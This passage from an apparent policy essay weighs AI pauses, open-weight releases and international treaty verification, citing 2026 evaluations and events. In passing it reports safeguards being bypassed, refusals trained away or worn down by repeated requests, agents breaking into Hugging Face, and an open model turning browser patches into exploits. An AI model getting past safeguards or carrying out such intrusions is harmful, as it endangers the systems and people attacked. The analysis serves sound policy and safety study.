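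Suppose the new technology is already a third more productive than the old one, which improves by 2% a year. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is as above, half of the sectors that switch would be unable to go back, and the discount rate is 6%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, a sector should adopt it if the damage from a disaster would be less than 1.19 times what the technology produces there. If it improves by 5% a year, the limit drops to 1.06 times, which excludes more sectors. In the early years, faster improvement can raise the limit instead, because the new technology also pulls further ahead of the old one.

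This suggests more caution if AI is improving quickly, as most people with short timelines expect. But the model only works if the growth rate stays below the discount rate, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some of them predict. It is also a model of adoption, not development, so companies could keep developing better AI while hospitals and banks waited to use it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans finds that if regulators learn from seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Schools may have to use AI to discover how it affects pupils, but using AI is an unacceptable way to find out whether it will cause an irreversible catastrophe.

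Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, cannot undo what it has done, and may know more than the regulator or care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Of the rules that give this protection, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. A regulator might abandon a fixed two-year pause after a year of reassuring evidence, for example, and companies would know that. However, the model has only one company and assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the foreign competitors that limit any real pause.

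### The 18-day shutdown in June 2026

The American government had already shown that it could stop people from using a leading model almost overnight. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

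*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what led to the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lawyers disputed whether export law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

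The shutdown partly supports the case for a late pause by showing that a government can act without waiting years for legislation. But the order restricted access to two finished models and did not forbid training new ones. It also relied on one company's claims about a competitor's product, while Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Rasser wants a permanent agency that can evaluate such claims and impose proportionate remedies. Without one, a late pause may look like political retaliation and lose support when it is needed.

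### The calls to pace the frontier

In September, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

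He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) listed OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk among those who responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors it could reach a market worth $30 trillion.

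*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in November. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said no incident had prompted the delay.

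In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He instead wants the law to make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

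The AI Futures Project replied the next day with estimates from its own forecasting model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Much as with catch-up growth, the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training begins in January, the company can use better methods than it had in November.

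Waiting periods do more because they slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

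The two-to-three-day figure means that the November delay gives legislators and other institutions hardly any extra time. Six weeks of security work may still prevent the theft of one particular model, even if equally capable models arrive almost as soon as before. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

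Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race. Amodei seems to think a much shorter slowdown, mainly within the United States, would be enough.

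Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race Amodei wants to slow. Amodei says a company influences others more when it leads, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

### The case against any pause

The strongest reason never to pause is that people would die whom AI might have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet a pause is responsible only for the deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a halt in training. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a pause postpones this by two years. At 62 million deaths a year, about 62 million more people would die, or just under 0.8% of the people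 now alive. Counting only lives, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. People who think the risk is 20% could easily believe that, but those who think it is 0.1% could not.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. AI development might move to military programmes, which a law may exempt, or to countries that take less care. A government might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using it after the pause ends. A temporary halt might become permanent because there is always a reason to wait a little longer. These dangers probably grow with the length of the pause. A longer pause is probably also harder to enforce, for the same reasons that compute thresholds go out of date. These problems are therefore better objections to a twenty-year ban than to a pause of a few months.

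### Does the best date depend on the timeline?

Suppose there is only enough political support for one year-long pause. It does 10 units of good if it comes in the last year before AI becomes dangerous, and 1 unit if it comes earlier. Let p be the probability that the coming year is that last year, and q the probability that a government that waits will recognise the right moment and manage to act. Pausing now is worth 10p + (1 − p), and waiting is worth 10q. If q is 50%, pausing now is better when p is above 44%. If q is 20%, pausing now is better when p is above 11%.

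Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so their p is presumably high enough to favour pausing now in either case. Ord's 20% for the next five years is about 4% a year, so he should prefer to wait.

The recommendation to halt development now therefore reverses with the timeline if political support and a technological lead can be used only once. A halt now would come at the best possible time if dangerous AI is a year away, but if it is twenty years away, the halt would gain almost nothing and forfeit a later pause worth 5 units on average when q is 50%. If support and the lead recover in the meantime, an early halt mostly wastes effort, and the timeline changes only how much priority a halt should get.

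A recommendation to pause when AI reaches an agreed capability does not reverse in this way, because the date of the pause moves with the timeline. Such a pause is less feasible on short timelines, because governments have less time to learn how to recognise that capability and to gain the power to act on it. The case for waiting periods between models depends least on the forecast, because they apply mainly when a much better model appears and so would impose little burden in years when progress is slow.

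## Should model weights be open if powerful AI is near, or only if it is far off?

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, unlike a government, which can end a pause in AI development that turns out to be a mistake. People will have copied the files, and the copies keep working whatever the developer or a government later decides. The usual view is that this makes open weights too dangerous if transformative AI is near, but that they are worthwhile if it is far off.

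### What a release gives away

Developers that keep their weights private can monitor how people use a model, ban those who abuse it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. They lose these options permanently when they publish the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because people who have the weights can often train the refusals away.

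Some open models barely refuse harmful requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. The model refused none of the tasks, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can repair their models.

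In return for these risks, users get a model that nobody else can change or switch off. They can adapt it and run it without sending their data to anyone, and safety researchers can examine its inner workings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Because a release is irreversible, it can be better to wait even when releasing looks good on balance. Suppose a release does 6 units of good if the model is safe and 20 units of harm if it is dangerous. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit to 5 units. Let u be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 6(1 − u) − 20u, which is positive if u is below 23%. Waiting has an expected value of 5(1 − u), because the developer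 would keep a dangerous model private. Waiting is therefore better if u is above about 5%. At 10%, the expected value is 3.4 for releasing now and 4.5 for waiting. But waiting gains little if another developer releases an equally capable model during that year.

### The usual argument

If dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, open releases could give them to criminals and hostile states before anyone has built defences. Open releases could also make AI harder to keep under human control, since nobody could correct or shut down every copy. If progress is slow, openness spreads power more widely, lets outside researchers find problems, and gives society time to adapt to each new capability.

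Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent supporters of openness, accept much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They list many policies that would help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, but open releases are not among them. They write that promoting competition through open models will help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing this policy cautiously and being ready to change course.

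This is close to a reversal, although the recommendation also depends on how powerful AI becomes. The argument applies better to a standing policy of openness than to any single release. A model released in December 2026 can help the same hackers whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. The date matters because it affects how soon a policy of releasing everything will cover a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. A government can end such a policy, even though it can't recall the models already released under it.

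### Concentration of power

Some people instead see the prospect of powerful AI as a reason to widen access to it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He doesn't argue for unconditional openness, and proposes a shared research programme with enough resources to compete. An article from the think tank Chatham House calls the concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce.

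Governments can exploit this concentration too. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the United States showed other countries the danger of depending on American AI when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Those countries may turn to Chinese models instead.

Concentration of power is probably a greater danger if timelines are short, because courts, competition regulators and voters would have less time to respond before one company or government gained a decisive lead. Someone who fears this more than terrorism might therefore want open weights precisely when transformative AI is near.

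Open weights are a limited remedy, however. The public usually gets a model that is months behind the best, and needs expensive chips to run the largest ones. Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, a laboratory might make a great deal of progress before the public gets a comparable model. Openness does more to protect customers from being cut off or badly treated. Alexander thinks it could determine whether someone owns their AI or is a "corporate serf".

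### The adaptation period

The danger of a release depends partly on how well society has prepared. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They recommend it alongside controls on AI development, because these controls become less feasible as more companies build advanced AI and also block beneficial uses.

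In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a capability and widely available models matching it. During this time people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare, for example by strengthening the computer systems of power companies, stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner doesn't think governments can keep a dangerous capability out of reach indefinitely, since the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. But she supports modest delays, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that preparation can begin sooner.

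Suppose open models match a capability L months after the first closed model has it, and defences take A months to put in place, starting when the closed model appears. If A is larger than L, society is exposed for A − L months. Otherwise, the defences are ready in time.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. But people could download Kimi's weights from 4 November, only 64 days after Claude reached that score, so defenders had 64 days to prepare for a freely available model at that level. If the necessary defences took 180 days, society would be exposed for 180 − 64 = 116 days.

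Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its tests. For general ability, Epoch found an average lag of about 3 months in 2025 and 4 months in 2026, so open models have not been catching up steadily. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

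| Lag before open models catch up | Exposure if defences take 1 month | If they take 6 months | If they take 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | none | 3.9 months | 21.9 months |
| 6.5 months (GLM-5.3, hacking) | none | none | 17.5 months |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | none | none | 15 months |

*The lags are measured or the middle of a measured range. The times needed for defences are illustrative.*

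How long defences take is harder to measure and probably matters more. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that since April 2026, new models have helped people find software flaws much faster, but not fix them faster. And a defence is complete only once users have installed it, which may take a hospital much longer than someone with a laptop. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

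The timeline determines how often society has to go through this process. Suppose each new dangerous capability leaves people exposed for six months. If one arrives every two years, people are exposed a quarter of the time and can recover in between. If one arrives every four months, they are always exposed, to an average of 1.5 threats at once. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats coincide with economic and political turmoil. She is also less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of anything similar.

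### Restriction or resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI makes society fragile. A policy that depends on keeping models in a few hands fails if someone steals the weights or discovers a cheaper way to train an equivalent. If many applications rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions also give fewer researchers the access they need to study safety.

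They would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, work whether or not a terrorist uses AI. They also expect automated searches for software flaws to help defenders more than attackers. Programs have outperformed people at finding these flaws for years, and they have become important defensive tools even though anyone can download them.

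Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open models are only a few months behind closed ones. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open weights, then perhaps approve every new model and limit where researchers may work. The essay compares this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. The government eventually abandoned that attempt, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

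Their own account of resilience suggests that it could be slow to build, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the American government isn't known for being good at this. If defences take years, a delay of a few months prevents only a small part of the exposure, but it is still useful while the work is under way. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

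People who expect rapid progress think this underestimates the problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer apply. The group also disputes that AI spreads slowly. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, even though hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool.

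Kapoor and Narayanan can answer the point about adoption, because their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they agree that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. Their answer is weaker if AI becomes able to defeat defences faster than people can build them. Whether it could is again the disagreement about superintelligence, and they already allow for that possibility in their concession about open models.

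Faster progress also makes a short delay in releasing weights more valuable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. At the new rate, a model six months behind the frontier would be about 2.8 times less capable, compared with about 1.7 times at the old rate. Defenders still have only six months to work, though they can use the more capable model.

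### Waiting for a warning

Alexander expects AI to advance quickly, but is neutral about open weights. He thinks governments rarely make the sacrifices needed to prepare for a disaster, but react strongly after a small one. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and he expects the first deaths to lead to a ban on open models. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political support that safety advocates need to address the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning.

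As he acknowledges, this argument is weaker if bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, because there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each takes four months, the interval lasts three years. Suppose terrorists make one serious attempt every two years on average, at random times. The chance of at least one attempt during the interval is then 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If each doubling takes one month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance falls to 31%.

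Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alert governments. Even so, a ban would not remove the models already in circulation, and other countries might not adopt it. His approach works best if progress is slow enough that the models available when the first attack happens can't be used for a much worse one.

### How much risk does another open model add?

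The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models, the internet and ordinary tools. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equivalent is already available.

AISI provides some of the best evidence on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. Running the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek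 didn't get as far.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So compared with closed models, it mainly offered a lower price and a lack of effective safeguards. It was also several months ahead of earlier open models.

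These results don't show how much damage open models cause. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how attackers really use AI. Open models have also been used for defence in at least one case, in which The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such defences can stop millions of later attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

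Amazon's release of Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026 illustrates how low the marginal risk of an open release may be. Raschka gives Ergo a score of 323, below the 337 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. A single score may obscure strengths in particular skills, and some businesses may trust Ergo more because it is American. But stopping its release would probably have done little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

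### Open models and the rules in late 2026

Most leading open models are Chinese. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came from outside China. American companies have since released more, including Ergo from Amazon and Beam, a programming model from the start-up Reflection AI (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

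Europe is further behind. Lambert's timeline lists two models from the French company Mistral in 2023 and no European models after that. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* recommends that the EU direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to European open developers, while building defences against powerful models that Europe doesn't control.

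The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to a dispute over whether the United States should restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic didn't sign. In its *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". That position leaves open what to do about models with dangerous capabilities, which Alexander says the industry expects within a year.

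The American government has not banned open model weights. In August the White House told companies about a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The exemption covers open models made by American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review an exempt model if its capabilities improved dramatically.

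The exemption seems backwards, because a review before release is the last chance to stop an open model but not a closed one. It is easier to defend while American open models lag behind closed ones, because the government will usually have seen the same capabilities in closed models months earlier. The exemption would be a serious gap if an American company released the weights of a frontier model.

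Congress is considering narrower limits on Chinese models. Zhou describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from using them and a proposed defence measure that would do the same for the military. Neither was law in October. Anthropic has also tried to stop competitors from training their models on Claude's outputs, and says they can now extract 90 to 99% less of its models' reasoning. If Chinese developers depend on such copying, Anthropic's efforts could lengthen the adaptation period without any limit on publishing weights.

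China's leader, Xi Jinping, has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. A Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web thinks Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for openness where developers can manage the risks responsibly, along with investment in public readiness.

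### Can a government change course in time?

The case for allowing open weights depends on whether a government could end the policy before a catastrophic release. Suppose the policy does 5 units of good if timelines are long and 20 units of harm if they are short, but has no effect if timelines are short and the government ends it in time. If the government never manages to end it in time, restricting open weights now is better when the probability of short timelines is above 5/25, or 20%. If the government has an even chance of ending it in time, the expected harm under short timelines falls to 10 units and the threshold rises to 33%. If it has a 90% chance, the expected harm falls to 2 units and the threshold rises to 71%.

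Ord's 20% for the next five years is therefore at the break-even probability if the government can't change course, and well below it otherwise. Kokotajlo's forecast of a little over 50% favours restriction in the first two cases but not the third.

The recommendation reverses with the timeline for a model that would be the first to make a catastrophic capability freely available. Permitting its release does lasting harm if the model arrives before defences do, but would be beneficial if defences had years to develop first. The timeline changes little for models that are less capable than those people can already download. The main question about a ban in one country is whether it could work, because Chinese developers would still determine how much time there is to adapt. People who fear concentrated power more than misuse dispute that short timelines favour restricting release, but their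 case for openness on short timelines is weaker than it looks as long as the leading laboratories keep their best models private.

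## Is there time for an international agreement, and is it wise to make one early?

A country that restricts open weights or halts training at home can't stop developers elsewhere from carrying on. An international agreement could, but governments usually take years to negotiate one. They may not finish in time if transformative AI comes soon, but if it comes late, rules agreed in 2027 may be poorly suited to the technology of the 2040s.

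### How long treaties take

| Treaty | First proposal or formal talks | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (American and Soviet missile launchers) | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 7 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests) | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 years |
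| START I (American and Soviet warheads) | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 years |

*The starting dates are debatable, because most of these treaties grew out of earlier proposals.*

These six treaties took ten years on average. At that pace, a treaty proposed today would come into force at the end of 2036. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so on his forecast the treaty has a slightly better than even chance of being in time. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on their forecast even a treaty that took three years, as SALT I did, would come too late.

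But the totals include years when leaders didn't much want a treaty. India's prime minister called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, and talks then started and stalled for most of a decade. After the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in under two weeks in July 1963, and the treaty was in force by October. They also made their task easier by not banning underground tests, which were left out because they were hard to detect (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Governments that badly want a deal, and limit it to what they can check, may need only a few months.

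### What inspectors could check

An AI agreement between rivals would probably have to begin with chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections could start immediately if governments let foreign inspectors into data centres. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

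Smaller data centres are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power demand, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think searches may become quite difficult below 100. Locating the large sites might take days or weeks.

Small sites matter because many of them could work together. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that a country could secretly spread one training run across several groups of, say, 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in just over two days and 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about eight months. An inspection system that reliably finds sites with 10,000 chips but often misses sites with 5,000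 would therefore leave a serious gap.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed this as unsolved. The owner could declare each computation, and inspectors could rerun a sample and compare the results, but the two countries may not trust each other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Such a record would help inspectors check declared work, but it wouldn't help them find undeclared chips.

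Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that devices able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. They think fitting the devices to existing chips would take another one to two years. If governments began serious work now, the system would be ready between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. An agreement made before then would have to rely mostly on people and cameras.

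Researchers have also moved from studying single techniques to studying whole systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. It draws on work such as *Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025.

### Why short timelines lead to opposite advice

Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 could reasonably conclude that a broad treaty is a waste of effort. Campos was 80% confident that people should be more wary of large-scale coordination if AGI came before 2030.

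Others, including Lifland, conclude from the same forecast that only a deal between the United States and China would be enough. Lifland thinks safety research needs far longer than the American lead allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral deal might therefore gain roughly four times as long as an American pause, but other countries would still have to join it.

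Both views can be true, because a treaty can be both necessary and unlikely, but they lead to different advice about how to use scarce time. If a deal has a 5% chance of success and would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the expected reduction from working towards it is one percentage point. A domestic law that has a 50% chance of passing and would lower the risk by one point has an expected reduction of half a point. The deal would be the worse choice if its chance of success were below 2.5%.

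Supporters of a deal also want to draft the text before leaders ask for it, so that it is ready if a crisis changes the leaders' minds. This is sensible on short timelines, since drafting takes few resources and the events of 1963 suggest that the political opportunity can come suddenly.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote such a text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, and they want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely.

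| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I | No party may build superintelligence, allow anyone in its territory to build it, or take steps that materially advance towards it. |
| II | Superintelligence means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission counts as trying to build it. |
| III | The United States and China form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The head of a technical body can change the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the Council agrees. |
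| IV | No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| V | Within 120 days, each party registers every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and places it in a declared facility. |
| VI | Inspectors monitor chip production and track new chips. Parties normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. |
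| VII | Inspectors continuously check how owners use the chips. If they can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off. |
| VIII–IX | Parties ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. |
| X | Parties gather intelligence, protect whistleblowers and can demand inspections of suspicious sites. |
| XI–XII | Parties try to settle disputes first, but may act to stop a persistent violator, for example by disabling its chips. |
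| XIII | The technical body tests models from the permitted but monitored range. |

The limit on training is strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, and Sacks's figure for today's leading models is about a thousand times the limit. Companies could not build a better general-purpose model, though people could keep using existing models and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

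The ban on research is the most controversial part. Without it, better algorithms would gradually make the limit on compute ineffective, as they do with any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They also concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider uncontrolled superintelligence worse in all the most important respects, including abuse, because without an agreement a handful of people might control it. They don't expect governments to sign soon, so they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add restrictions in stages as political support grows.

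The draft agreement may be better suited to starting a halt than to ending one. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research and agreement that the methods work, but it leaves the details open. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought they were no longer necessary.

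### Plan A

The best-known alternative would slow AI development instead of stopping it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes what the group wants to happen, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. The group calls its recommendation Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

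Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly and under supervision, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their governments would ban runaway feedback in which AI rapidly improves AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the extra decade is for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast.

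Plan A should be easier to accept than the draft agreement because people would keep getting better AI, but it is probably harder to verify. The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations unless it has an exemption. Inspectors under Plan A would have to distinguish permitted progress at the frontier from progress that is too fast, which requires understanding what the laboratories are doing.

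The scenario may also allow too much time to reach a deal. It came out in July 2026 and assumed that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the group has since shortened its forecasts. Lifland wants to negotiate a slowdown deal during a pause. The deal could be either Plan A or the draft agreement, which he calls Plan S. If the talks fail, his Plan B includes trying to slow China down.

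### What Trump and Xi have agreed

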